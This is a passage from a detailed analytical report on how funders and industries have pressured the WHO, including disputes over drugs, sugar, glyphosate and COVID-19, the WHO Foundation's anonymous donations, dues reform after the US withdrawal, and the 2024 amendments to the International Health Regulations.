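In 1977 the WHO published its first list of essential medicines, which people should always be able to get at affordable prices. The historian Theodore Brown (2020) writes in *The United States and the World Health Organization* that the United States refused to pay its dues in 1985 because the latest list harmed American drug companies. The People's Health Movement (2018) reports this more cautiously, as an interpretation that many people held. If Brown is right, this is the clearest case of a government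 punishing the WHO for a technical judgement.

Records from the time mostly point to a cause other than the dispute over drugs. The cuts that GAO examined came from the Kassebaum Amendment and the deficit-reduction law, which affected agencies across the UN. The amendment was due to take $79 million from the UN and six of its agencies in fiscal year 1987. The WHO's share was $13.6 million, and the World Meteorological Organization, which had no part in the drugs dispute, was due to lose $0.8 million under the same formula. American officials in Geneva also told the auditors that their government used gifts to favour particular WHO programmes, including essential drugs. It probably would not have given that programme extra money if it had been trying to end it.

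The People's Health Movement adds that the United States paid only 20% of its dues to all UN agencies in 1985. This appears to misstate the amendment's 20% cap, which took effect later.

Drug policy may have played a small part in the American funding shortfall. The deficit cuts for 1986 hit the WHO harder than they hit agencies that the State Department considered more responsive to American interests, but the difference was only $1.3 million on dues of about $62 million. Late payment did far more damage. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Endangering World Health* reported that the WHO had received none of this money by mid-December 1986. Halfdan Mahler, then Director-General, complained that people hostile to the UN were punishing his agency indiscriminately.

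The drug industry did lobby the American government, and it was pleased with the results. In November 1985 the WHO held a conference in Nairobi on drug use. Health activists wanted an international code on drug marketing and a "medical needs" test, which would keep a safe and effective drug off the market unless it was better or cheaper than existing ones. They got neither, and Mahler said repeatedly that the WHO should not become a regulator above governments.

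Gerald Mossinghoff, who headed the American drug makers' association, reported all this to his board in a letter (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 2022). He thanked the American government for keeping the Nairobi meeting "from getting out of control" and expected Western governments to oppose funding for the follow-up committees, but he did not mention withheld dues.

The industry probably helped to stop a code, mainly through ordinary diplomacy, but it did not stop the list, which the WHO still updates every two years. In *The World Health Assembly Should Get Back to Health*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused WHO staff of pursuing many of the code's aims under another name.

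A few years earlier, lobbying the WHO's biggest funder, the United States, had failed to stop a code restricting how companies marketed infant formula. In April 1981 Abbott Laboratories, which made formula, urged the White House to vote against the code. The United States cast the only vote against it, and the code passed by 118 votes to 1.

### Sugar

In April 2003 the sugar industry threatened the WHO's funding in writing over a diet report that the WHO and the UN's food agency were about to publish. The report, by independent experts, recommended that people get less than 10% of their energy from "free" sugars, meaning added sugar and the sugar in honey, syrups and fruit juice.

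The Sugar Association, which represents American growers and refiners, wrote to Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General, that it would "exercise every avenue available to expose the dubious nature" of the report. According to CBS News, these included asking Congress to challenge the $406 million that the United States gave the WHO. The association also told Brundtland to cancel the launch. It and six other industry groups asked the American health secretary to get the report withdrawn, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Sugar industry threatens to scupper WHO* (2003).

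Dues can account for less than half of the $406 million. The WHO's dues-funded budget was frozen at about $843 million for two years, and 22% of that is $185 million. Most of the money at risk was therefore gifts, which Congress could cut without breaking any obligation.

The WHO published the report on schedule with the 10% limit in it. The industry's scientific case was also weak. The industry relied on a report by the American Institute of Medicine to argue that 25% was safe, but the institute's president wrote to the health secretary to warn that people were misinterpreting the institute's report.

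The sugar industry got much of what it wanted in 2004, when the World Health Assembly adopted a global strategy on diet that advised people only to "limit the intake of free sugars". *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* credits an international trade body, the World Sugar Research Organisation, with keeping the 10% limit out of WHO policy. Geoffrey Cannon (2014), in *Sugar. WHO World Health Assembly. Big Sugar and the corridors of power*, recalls that the American delegation reminded the WHO that the United States paid 22% of its income, and told it that a technical agency had no right to set standards.

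Cannon was at that Assembly, and he is openly hostile to the industry and to the Bush administration, so his account should be read with some caution. Even he thinks ideology drove the Americans more than the sugar industry's money did. Sugar-growing countries had their own reasons to oppose a limit, and they have many votes.

The limit has come and gone depending on who settled the text.

| Year | Document | Who settled the text | Limit on sugar |
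|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO report on diet | Experts | Under 10% of energy |
| 1992 | World declaration on nutrition | Governments | None |
| 2003 | WHO and UN food agency report | Experts | Under 10% |
| 2004 | Global strategy on diet | Governments | None |
| 2015 | WHO guideline | Experts and WHO staff | Under 10%, and preferably under 5% |

The experts faced heavy pressure too. Philip James, who wrote the 1990 report, told the Guardian that forty ambassadors had written to the WHO to demand the report's removal. The number stayed in, but governments largely ignored it.

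*Textual analysis of sugar industry influence* (Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) offers a more systematic test for the 2015 guideline. It compares the draft with the final version to see whether industry comments had changed it. Software scored each word by how often it appeared in two submissions from industry and two from health groups, then averaged the word scores for each version. On a scale from 0 (closest to industry) to 1 (closest to the health groups), the draft scored 0.25 and the final version 0.24.

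The main change was that "low" appeared 22 times instead of 9, mostly in descriptions of the evidence. The final text calls the evidence for the 5% limit "very low quality". Industry had attacked that evidence, but the WHO's own method for writing guidelines includes grading evidence, so the change could simply be good practice.

The score is a rough measure. It put the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American health group, at 0.10, closer to the industry end than Food Industry Asia at 0.25. The WHO kept both limits after the consultation, which is more convincing evidence than the score. The study also compares two public documents, so it could not detect anything that happened before the WHO released the draft.

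### Glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a semi-autonomous part of the WHO, convenes outside experts to judge whether substances can cause cancer. In March 2015, 16 of these experts classified glyphosate, the key ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. American and European regulators disagreed. IARC uses only published research, whereas regulators also accept unpublished company studies. IARC also judges whether a substance can cause cancer without estimating the danger at the doses people normally get.

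In December 2017 three Republican congressmen warned IARC that Congress "may reconsider U.S. taxpayer funding" unless the agency became more open, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *US House science committee warns IARC it 'may reconsider taxpayer funding'*. Their committee held a hearing on the glyphosate review in February 2018. That June, House members proposed a spending bill that would stop the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, from funding IARC until IARC reformed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Facing accusations that its cancer designations are politicized* (2018). *The disinformation playbook* reports that Monsanto worked with members of Congress on the threats to IARC's funding.

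The NIH looked like a minor donor in IARC's total accounts but paid for much of one programme, as the Gates Foundation did with polio. The NIH had given IARC more than $48 million since 1985, or about $1.5 million a year. Mother Jones' *Here's the Worst, Anti-Science Idea of the Week from the Republican Congress* (2018) put IARC's yearly budget at $34 million and concluded that a cut would make little difference. That is true of the agency as a whole, but an NIH institute was the main funder of IARC's classification programme, according to *IARC Monographs*, a review of the programme.

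IARC did not give way. In a letter of January 2018 (IARC 2018), its director, Christopher Wild, thanked the NIH for its support, defended the classification and asked the committee to respect the agency's legal immunity. The congressmen had alleged that an adviser with links to lawyers suing over glyphosate had swayed the group. Wild replied that IARC had known of no such links, and that the adviser had attended as an invited specialist, who could speak but not take part in the evaluation. Monsanto had an observer at the meeting on similar terms. The UN AI Panel also has to decide how far experts with ties to companies may take part in its work.

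The congressmen also pointed to a large study of American farm workers, which found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Wild answered that the experts had weighed the study's earlier results against other studies that did find a link, and that it would be wrong to guess how they would judge its 2017 update. His point about procedure is fair, but it doesn't settle the scientific objection, and the agency's resistance to its funders doesn't show that its conclusion was right.

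Scientists still disagree about glyphosate, as PBS News reports in *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). In November 2026, NIH researchers released three preliminary analyses linking it to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides. Political pressure on IARC has also continued. In June, Fisher (2026) reported in *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits* that the Trump administration had moved to reduce the agency's influence.

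IARC's structure made it hard to pressure. The threat came almost three years after the verdict. By then the experts had gone home, and Wild could not change their conclusion on his own. Funders could more easily influence which topics IARC reviews. An advisory group had recommended over 80 substances and other agents for review, and IARC's own staff picked glyphosate and four others for the 2015 meeting. Staff worried about a grant could pick less controversial agents without altering any findings, though there is no evidence that they have.

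### COVID-19 and Chinese money

In April 2020 President Trump froze American funding for the WHO and accused it of "severely mismanaging and covering up" the spread of the coronavirus. Some critics went further and argued that the WHO had delayed declaring an international emergency because it feared losing Chinese money.

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General declares an emergency after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree, and Tedros held off. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January and declared an emergency on 30 January, so the dispute concerns a delay of eight days.

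China was not a large funder. In 2018–19, the last full budget period before the outbreak, it paid about $76 million in dues and $10 million in gifts. The United States gave roughly ten times as much. China's share of dues then rose to 12%, or about $115 million for 2020–21, but that was only 1.4% of the $8 billion in the WHO's final budget for those years. China also owed its dues whatever the WHO decided. It gave the WHO $20 million in March and $30 million in April for the pandemic, both after the declaration.

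China's control of the information is a simpler explanation than money and has better evidence behind it. Nobody can rule out that the WHO was hoping for larger gifts later, since its accounts wouldn't show that.

The WHO had no power to enter China or demand data. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings in early January at which WHO officials complained that China was telling them too little. In public they praised China's openness, and they had reason to think they would lose what access they had if they criticised it. The same problem affected the WHO's joint study with China on the origins of the virus. When the study came out in March 2021, Tedros said the team had struggled to get raw data and that he did not consider the team's assessment of a possible laboratory accident extensive enough.

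The WHO has also been slow to act when little of its own funding was at stake. It declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after the outbreak became public. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone each paid close to the minimum dues, about $10,000 over two years. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed WHO officials worrying that a declaration would anger the three governments and hurt their economies. The WHO does not always defer to governments, however. Brundtland openly criticised China during the 2003 SARS outbreak, though she was in her last months as director-general and was not facing re-election.

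The World Health Assembly asked for a review of the pandemic response, and Tedros appointed two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, to lead an independent panel. The panel's report of May 2021 was fairly critical, though letting an agency head pick his own investigators invites suspicion. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one, and blamed slow and cautious rules for the delay. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, which makes it doubtful that an earlier warning would have changed much.

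The panel warned that the WHO's precarious financing was "a major risk to the integrity and independence of its work" (Jerving, 2021, *WHO official says earmarked funding risks 'paralyzing' agency*). The warning was general, and the panel did not attribute the January delay to Chinese payments. Its proposals on access fit the evidence better, because even a better-funded WHO would have needed China's permission to investigate in Wuhan.

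### Rules on private money

The WHO's main safeguard against private influence is a framework that the Assembly adopted in 2016 after long and difficult negotiations. It covers non-governmental organisations, companies, philanthropic foundations and universities. The WHO must check each one for conflicts of interest before working with it, and publishes details about them in a register. It may not work with the tobacco or arms industries, and it generally may not take money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project being funded. Vaccine and drug makers do, however, contribute under a separate agreement on influenza.

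These rules address a real danger, but they would not have stopped the pressure in the cases above, where drug makers, sugar producers and reportedly Monsanto worked through the American government. The framework does not govern what member states ask for, so a state can still carry an industry's demands into the Assembly.

### The WHO Foundation

The WHO Foundation, launched in 2020, is a separate Swiss charity that raises money for the WHO from companies and wealthy people whom the WHO cannot easily approach itself. Tedros said at the launch that it would bring the WHO more unearmarked money.

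*Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) examines the donations that the Foundation had disclosed up to the end of 2023. These totalled $82.8 million, of which 62% was anonymous. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's data.

| Period | From named donors | From anonymous donors | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $18.6 million | $9.6 million | 34% |
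| 2022 | $10.5 million | $27.9 million | 73% |
| 2023 | $2.1 million | $14.0 million | 87% |
| Whole period | $31.2 million | $51.6 million | 62% |

Anonymous money halved in 2023, but its share still rose because named donors almost disappeared. One anonymous gift of over $11 million made up more than two-thirds of that year's total. Without it, the anonymous share would have been between a half and three-fifths. Maani and colleagues also graded the Foundation on a scale designed for think tanks, with a higher threshold for large gifts. Its grade fell from a B in the first period to a D in 2022 and 2023. Unlike the Foundation, the WHO names every contributor.

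Little of the money was flexible. Donors assigned just under $40 million to the Foundation's own operations, which is about 48% of everything disclosed, though the paper gives 56%. According to Cravero's *The WHO Foundation* (2022), the Foundation had agreed to pass 70–80% of its funds to the WHO over any two years. The share assigned to operations is hard to reconcile with that agreement, but the disclosures are not audited accounts, so they don't prove that the Foundation broke it.

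Cravero thought the Foundation was worth the risk because it must spend its money on programmes that the WHO has approved. The Foundation's spokesperson told US Right to Know (*WHO Foundation's growing 'dark money' problem raises conflict of interest concerns*) that it knows who all its donors are and runs the same checks on them whether or not their names are public. Its chief executive has said that donors ask for anonymity to avoid being pestered or targeted for money. These answers are reasonable, but outsiders have to take the checks on trust. The Foundation's gift policy excludes makers of tobacco and firearms but does not mention alcohol, sugary drinks or fossil fuels. After criticism of an early donation from Nestlé, which sells infant formula, the Foundation refused to take more from the company.

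Rachel Bonnifield of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, told US Right to Know that the anonymous gifts, at about 1% of the WHO's budget request, were too small to threaten its independence. The Foundation's disclosed donations for 2022 and 2023 together equal about 0.5% of the WHO's final budget for those years, and much of that money never reached the WHO.

A small gift can still matter a lot to the department that receives it. Meta, which owns Facebook, funded work in the WHO department that handles communications and digital health while health misinformation on social media was a public controversy. The WHO Foundation also advertises "unparalleled access to WHO" when describing its work with companies, and a donor may value that access more than any project. Nobody has shown that a gift through the Foundation changed a WHO finding, but gifts too small to buy influence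 don't bring in enough money to justify the suspicion they cause.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Threats to cut the WHO's funding have worked when governments were about to vote and could prevent the cut by voting differently. They have mostly failed against panels of outside experts, whose salaries did not depend on the money and whose findings a Director-General could not easily change. This pattern is real, but the known cases exaggerate how well the WHO resists, because a threat usually becomes public when somebody refuses to give in.

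The public record can look the same whether or not an agency's staff quietly drop findings that would annoy a major funder, so it can understate the funder's influence. In a hypothetical case, an agency considers 20 such findings and its staff drop 8. The funder threatens the agency over 6 of the remaining 12, and the agency gives way once. Outsiders would see one success in six threats and conclude that the agency was fairly independent, but the funder would have got its way on 9 of the 20 findings.

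A little evidence shows how industry lobbies before it makes a threat. James said that someone asked him to stop sending emails about sugar, because the food industry would hear of each one within 24 hours and start telephoning and arranging dinners. In 2015 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, said that sugary drinks contributed to obesity. Emails quoted in *Public Meets Private* show Alex Malaspina, a former head of a research institute that Coca-Cola helped to found, suggesting that a famous scientist visit her. He also described how he had successfully lobbied her predecessors. None of this involved a threat to the budget, and it became known only because the emails came out.

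An agency short of resources can be easier to influence, even if no funder intends it. For *The Political Economy of the World Health Organization Model Lists*, Jenei (2025) interviewed 29 people with direct experience of the essential medicines list, including WHO staff, campaigners and drug company employees. She found that the programme lacked staff and data, which gave outsiders more influence. Outside applicants propose drugs for the list and submit the supporting evidence, so a small staff is less able to check it properly.

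Self-censorship would be easier to detect if agencies published the topics they considered as well as the ones they chose. IARC already does this in part by publishing its advisory group's list of more than 80 candidates, so anyone can compare that list with the topics the agency later reviewed and ask why the rest had to wait.

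## Have higher dues made the WHO more independent?

Governments have mainly tried to reduce the WHO's dependence on donors by raising dues. They set the goal in 2022 and have since approved two increases of 20%. So far this hasn't made the agency more independent, mainly because the United States, which owed 22% of all dues, stopped paying. The other members' extra dues have roughly replaced what the United States used to owe, and the WHO has slightly less money to allocate as it chooses than before.

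### The 2022 decision

In January 2021 the Executive Board set up a working group on the gap between what the world expected of the WHO and the money it had (WHO, 2025). On the group's recommendation, the Assembly agreed in May 2022 to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* gives the goal as $2.182 billion, half of the two-year base budget at the time (about $4.36 billion).

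The 2022 decision set a goal without committing members to pay more. They vote on each increase along with the next two-year budget, so a government that accepted the goal can still object when each one comes up. Members approved the first 20% increase in May 2023 and the second in May 2025. The WHO's regional office for the Americas, PAHO (2024), put the second increase at $229.6 million.

Tedros said in *WHO Director-General's opening remarks* (2026) that members are due to vote on three more increases, in May 2027, 2029 and 2031. The last would first affect the 2032–33 budget, two years after the deadline. Anderson's *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase* (2025) reports that Tedros had warned the Executive Board of this delay in February 2025. PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* still gave the date as 2030–31 that May.

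### The investment round

Because dues would rise slowly, the WHO also sought voluntary contributions that were more predictable and flexible. In May 2024 it launched its first investment round, a campaign to raise this money for its 2025–28 strategy and to find new donors.

Critics had objected to the plan a year earlier. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Budget Replenishment Text Keeps Door Open to 'Earmarked' Donations* reported on a leaked draft that let donors keep earmarking, although the working group had advised the WHO to move away from it. Many people believed the United States had made continued earmarking a condition of its support. Four civil society groups condemned the draft as "the institutionalisation of the earmarked contribution". KM Gopakumar of the Third World Network, a campaign group, also feared that foundations and companies would control the WHO's priorities through a proposed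 investors' forum.

"Institutionalisation" is a bit strong, because the WHO was already taking billions of dollars in earmarked gifts. But the critics had a good point, because a fundraising round with no rule about the conditions donors attach leaves each donor with the same reason to earmark as before.

The round had raised $1.7 billion by February 2025, towards a four-year budget of $11.15 billion. European countries supplied 77% of the money raised. China pledged $20 million and Qatar $4 million, while Brazil and Saudi Arabia co-hosted fundraising events but pledged nothing. Donors promised at least another $210 million in May 2025. The campaign did better at finding new donors. Health Policy Watch counted more than 40 first-time contributors, most of them low- and middle-income countries.

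It's harder to say whether the money became more flexible. Unconditional gifts to the base budget for 2024–25 had reached $398 million by March 2025, compared with $238 million at the same point two years earlier. But the most tightly earmarked gifts also rose from 87% of all gifts in 2022–23 to 91%, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a blog post from May 2026. Both can be true because the first figure is an amount for the base budget alone and the second is a share of all gifts. The round doesn't seem to have caused the increase in earmarking, but it didn't reverse it.

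### What the American exit cost

President Trump gave notice of the American withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The one-year notice period ended on 22 January 2026 with the country's dues for 2024 and 2025 still unpaid. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at $278 million. The State Department said the US would make no payments before leaving, and the WHO maintains that the withdrawal isn't complete until the US pays.

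When the United States decided to leave the WHO, its dues proved no safer than its gifts, and the WHO lost both long before American membership ended. By May 2025 the WHO had removed $261 million of American dues from its forecast for 2024–25. It had also removed $259 million of unspent American gifts, including $125 million for the base budget, $100 million for emergencies and $33 million for polio. Together, these losses came to more than half of the $900 million that the United States had been due to provide for those two years. The WHO can at least record the unpaid dues as a debt.

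Losing the dues probably did more damage per dollar than losing the gifts. In March 2025 the base budget was 96% funded, counting gifts the WHO still expected, but the agency was $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff. Half of that gap was at headquarters. Most of the money in hand was reserved for particular programmes and couldn't pay staff elsewhere. Work on universal health coverage, which includes most of the disease programmes, had 108% of its approved budget, while work on health emergencies had 62%. The WHO found $148 million in quick savings, nearly half of it by restricting travel.

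The WHO secretariat cut its proposed base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion in February 2025, and the World Health Assembly approved $4.2 billion in May. The approved budget is 21% less than the original proposal, but only about 15% less than the base budget for 2024–25.

The WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists cuts of 14% or 15% in each of the six regions and 23% at headquarters. The headquarters figure may be too high, because the same table has a new line of $140 million for "global technical centres". If headquarters used to pay for that work, its cut was also about 14%. Cuts this even look more like a bargain among members than a judgement about where the work mattered most. They are also a poor guide to what each office can spend, because the WHO still has to find the money. Its budget director, Imre Hollo, said most regions'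 budgets still exceeded their projected spending after the cuts.

The WHO's workforce fell by nearly 10% in 2025, to 8,569 people, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Health Policy Watch reported in early 2026 that the WHO was losing a quarter of its staff, but that figure presumably includes jobs that were due to end later. The WHO cut the number of departments at its headquarters from 67 to 36. It also stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, and handed parts of its humanitarian work to other UN agencies.

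Support for the WHO's emergency contingency fund fell by more than 30% during 2025. In May 2026, the day before the Assembly opened, the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. A week later, British representatives told the Executive Board they were worried that the emergencies programme did not have enough money.

### Argentina and the price of leaving

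Argentina gave notice in March 2025 that it would withdraw. The WHO loses little money, since Argentina's dues for 2026 were $3.4 million, about 0.5% of the total. The departure matters more as a precedent. In May 2026 the Assembly only "noted" Argentina's letter, as BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reported.

The WHO has handled departures this way before. Seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The WHO refused to accept their withdrawals and listed them as inactive members. A few years later it let them return for a fraction of what they owed. This is a sensible way to make it easier for countries to rejoin, but it also means a government can stop paying, leave and expect a discount when it returns.

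The WHO's other penalty is to suspend a member's vote. The Assembly moved to suspend the American vote in May 2026, but this is unlikely to trouble the US government, which says it has already left the organization. Few governments wanted to discuss the American exit. When the Executive Board met in February, Israel was the only one of its 34 members to comment on it, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

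### How much of the budget do dues cover?

Published figures for dues as a share of the base budget range from 17% to 40%. Readers can use the WHO's own documents to work out which are right.

If a 20% increase is worth $229.6 million, dues for a two-year budget rose from $1,148 million to $1,378 million. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) lists draft bills for 2026 that total $693 million with the United States and $537 million without it. Doubled for a two-year budget, these come to $1,386 million and $1,075 million. The first total is slightly above $1,378 million because the American bill is about $4 million a year more than an exact 22%. The WHO did not spread the American share among the other members, so their dues do not make up for its loss.

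| Dues for 2026–27 | Amount | Share of $5.3 billion | Share of $4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States | $1,378 million | 26% | 33% |
| Without the United States | $1,075 million | 20% | 26% |

Cutting the budget lifted the share from 26% to 33% without adding a dollar. Leaving out the United States brings it back to 26%, which is what the WHO would have had if nobody had left and nobody had cut anything. But 26% of the smaller budget is about $300 million less. A rising share of dues is therefore a poor sign of independence when the budget is falling. (The budgets of the individual offices add up to nearer $4.27 billion, which lowers the last column by about half a point.)

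Health Policy Watch's figure of 40% probably refers to all of the WHO's flexible funding. For dues alone to reach that share, they would have to total $1.68 billion, more than all members owe even if the United States pays. In 2024–25 the WHO expected flexible money to make up 42% of the funding for its base budget: 19% from dues, 9% from unconditional gifts and 14% from administrative charges deducted from other gifts. For 2026–27 the African region's $447 million in flexible funding was 24% of the worldwide total, which was therefore about $1.9 billion, or 44% of the base budget.

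The WHO's charge on gifts supplied about a third of its flexible money in 2024–25, so if donors give less for projects they choose, the WHO also loses some of the money it controls.

The 17% is the share for 2024–25, when the United States did not pay. The Center for Global Development is right that dues had fallen, from about 22% of the base budget in 2022–23. They should recover to around 26% in 2026–27 if the remaining members pay in full, but 46 members besides the United States failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year.

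Without the two increases, the remaining members would owe about $746 million for 2026–27. The increases added $328 million to that, slightly more than the $303 million lost through the American exit. So the reform has mainly replaced American money. The African committee's paper reports that flexible funding worldwide still fell by 6%.

The exit also makes the goal harder to reach. The remaining members would have to double their dues to bring in $2.182 billion, which would take four more 20% increases instead of the planned three.

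### China's objections

The new dues fell most heavily on China. Its share of the scale rose from 15% to 20%, and its yearly bill from $87.6 million to $137.8 million. Based on the WHO's draft bills, the new UN scale, which reflects the growth of China's economy, added $27 million, and the 20% increase in dues added another $23 million.

At the Executive Board in February 2025, China's representative complained that the WHO had not explained clearly how much members would pay. He asked for other options, including an increase of only 5%. The smaller increase would have saved China about $17 million a year and reduced the WHO's dues from all remaining members by a total of about $67 million a year.

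Chile and Peru also worried about the burden, though their yearly dues were set to rise by only about $165,000 and $63,000. A week later China objected to the increase, citing the "sluggish" world economy. By then only one other state still opposed it, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

The African states all supported the increase in dues, which cost them little. Ethiopia, which spoke in favour, had only $11,490 added to its yearly bill. The same mismatch between countries' voting power and their payments had annoyed Washington in the 1980s. Trump had complained for years that China paid the WHO too little, and the new scale would have largely fixed that. For 2026 the United States would have owed $156 million, only about $18 million more than China.

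The Assembly approved the increase without objection in May 2025, and China announced that it would contribute $500 million over five years. It was unclear whether this included the higher dues, but it may well have. Health Policy Watch also reported a Chinese commitment of $50 million a year, which together with the $50 million rise in China's yearly dues would come to $500 million over five years. Either way, China's gifts remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

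### Depending on donors or on large payers

One view of these events is that dues protect an agency from donors' choices, and that the WHO needed higher dues sooner. Another is that dues only shift an agency's dependence from its largest donors to its largest dues payers.

Decent evidence supports the first view. The WHO set aside about $100 million, almost half of the first increase, for a steady presence in the countries where it works. It also put 11% of its flexible money for technical work into health data in countries, partly because donors showed little interest in the subject.

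Governments are also less likely to cut dues than voluntary contributions when they need to save money. According to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), Germany's draft budget for 2027 sharply cuts spending on global health but slightly raises its dues to the WHO. A government can end a voluntary contribution by not renewing it, but it owes dues for as long as the country is a member.

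As the second view holds, higher dues don't spread the burden more widely. With the United States gone, China owes 26% of the dues the WHO can hope to collect, more than the 22% the United States owed. China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France together owe 52%, and the ten largest payers owe 67%. The ten largest contributors of all kinds supplied 57% of the WHO's funds in 2024–25, so dues come from a slightly narrower group than the WHO's money as a whole.

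Dues are a blunter means of influence than donations. A donor can fund one programme and not another without threatening anybody. A government that wants to withhold its dues from one programme has to withhold them from the whole agency, in public, and risks losing its vote if it does so for long enough. Most governments will rarely want to go that far.

The size of each payment matters too. If China stopped paying, the WHO would lose about $276 million over two years, or between 6% and 7% of its base budget. That is less than the $520 million that the United States took out of the 2024–25 budget. The United States could do more damage because it was both the largest dues payer and one of the largest donors.

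On balance, higher dues seem to have made the WHO more independent, because they give it more freedom to choose its work from year to year. The major exception is when a large member leaves. Higher dues don't protect the WHO from that loss and may even make it harder to absorb, because dues pay for so many of the permanent staff.

### Money and the next Director-General

In May 2025 the WHO still had to raise about $1.65 billion for its 2026–27 budget. By November the gap had fallen to about $1 billion. In May 2026 the EU's *WHA79* statement put it at 15% of the budget, or about $630 million, which is close to the figure from early that year. Think Global Health's estimate of nearly $1 billion may therefore be out of date. The WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 and took in $3.1 billion, so it was drawing on its reserves. The EU admitted that members are partly responsible for the balance between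 flexible and earmarked money.

Members will elect a new Director-General in May 2027, at the Assembly that is due to vote on the next increase in dues. KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) lists seven candidates, including Li Song, proposed by China, and nominees of Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which gave little or nothing in the first months of the investment round. The candidates took part in a public forum in Geneva on 18 and 19 November 2026, and the field will narrow to three in January.

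A guest essay in Geneva Health Files' *Leading The World Health Organization* argues that each candidate for Director-General should state goals for both dues and gifts. Mubashar Sheikh and Ren Minghui, who both have long experience of the WHO, argue in *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?* (2026) that people should be questioning governments rather than the candidates, because a Director-General can propose reforms but only governments can authorise and finance them.

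Another 20% increase would bring the remaining members' dues to about $1.29 billion for 2028–29, or 31% of a base budget of $4.2 billion. On the current scale, China would pay about $28 million more a year. Candidates have reason to be careful about this subject, because the governments that choose the winner would also pay the higher dues.

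## What did the 2024 health rules and the pandemic agreement change?

While governments argued over the WHO's money, they were also rewriting the rules for health emergencies. COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in the International Health Regulations, and in January 2022 the Executive Board urged members to consider amending the regulations. World leaders had also called for a new pandemic treaty. Members decided to pursue the amendments and the treaty at the same time (Berman and Sharma, 2024).

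The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations have bound most states since September 2025. The pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, doesn't bind anyone yet, because governments are still negotiating an annex that must be finished before the agreement can take effect. Neither text lets the WHO order a government to do anything.

### What the Regulations already required

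The Regulations date from 1951, and members last rewrote them thoroughly in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. They cover 196 states (the 194 usually counted as WHO members, plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See), according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024).

A government that finds an unusual outbreak must assess it with a decision chart attached to the Regulations. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment and then keep sending details such as case numbers and laboratory results. Governments must also maintain laboratories, disease surveillance and an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. If the WHO hears about an outbreak from someone else, it asks the government to confirm the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

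These duties are legally binding but, as KFF notes, nobody can enforce them. A government that hides an outbreak breaks international law but faces no penalty from the WHO.

Only the Director-General can declare an international emergency (formally, a "public health emergency of international concern"). He first consults the government of the affected country. If it agrees that there is an emergency, he asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If he and the government can't agree within 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is an emergency. The government can present its case to the committee but can't have the meeting postponed. The committee should include at least one expert whom that government nominated. The Director-General makes the final decision and can overrule both the government and the committee.

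Once the Director-General has declared an emergency, he issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", so a government may ignore them. The measures they may cover include quarantine, compulsory vaccination and refusing entry to travellers, a list that is fairly alarming if read without that definition.

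Ayelet Berman, a health law scholar, told FactCheck.org for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* that governments that don't follow the WHO's recommendations may still face international scrutiny and a political backlash. That pressure was not very effective during COVID-19. Gian Luca Burci, another legal scholar, pointed out in the same article that several states closed their borders completely or imposed mass lockdowns when the WHO was recommending neither.

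The Regulations do more to restrain governments that impose excessive measures. Their binding rules limit border closures but never require them. A state may adopt stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but they must not restrict travel or intrude on people more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the state must give the WHO its reasons, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

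### What the amendments added

The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting, after the talks nearly collapsed. The full text is in the Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

The best-known change is a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must first find that there is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must also meet four conditions:

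- It is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
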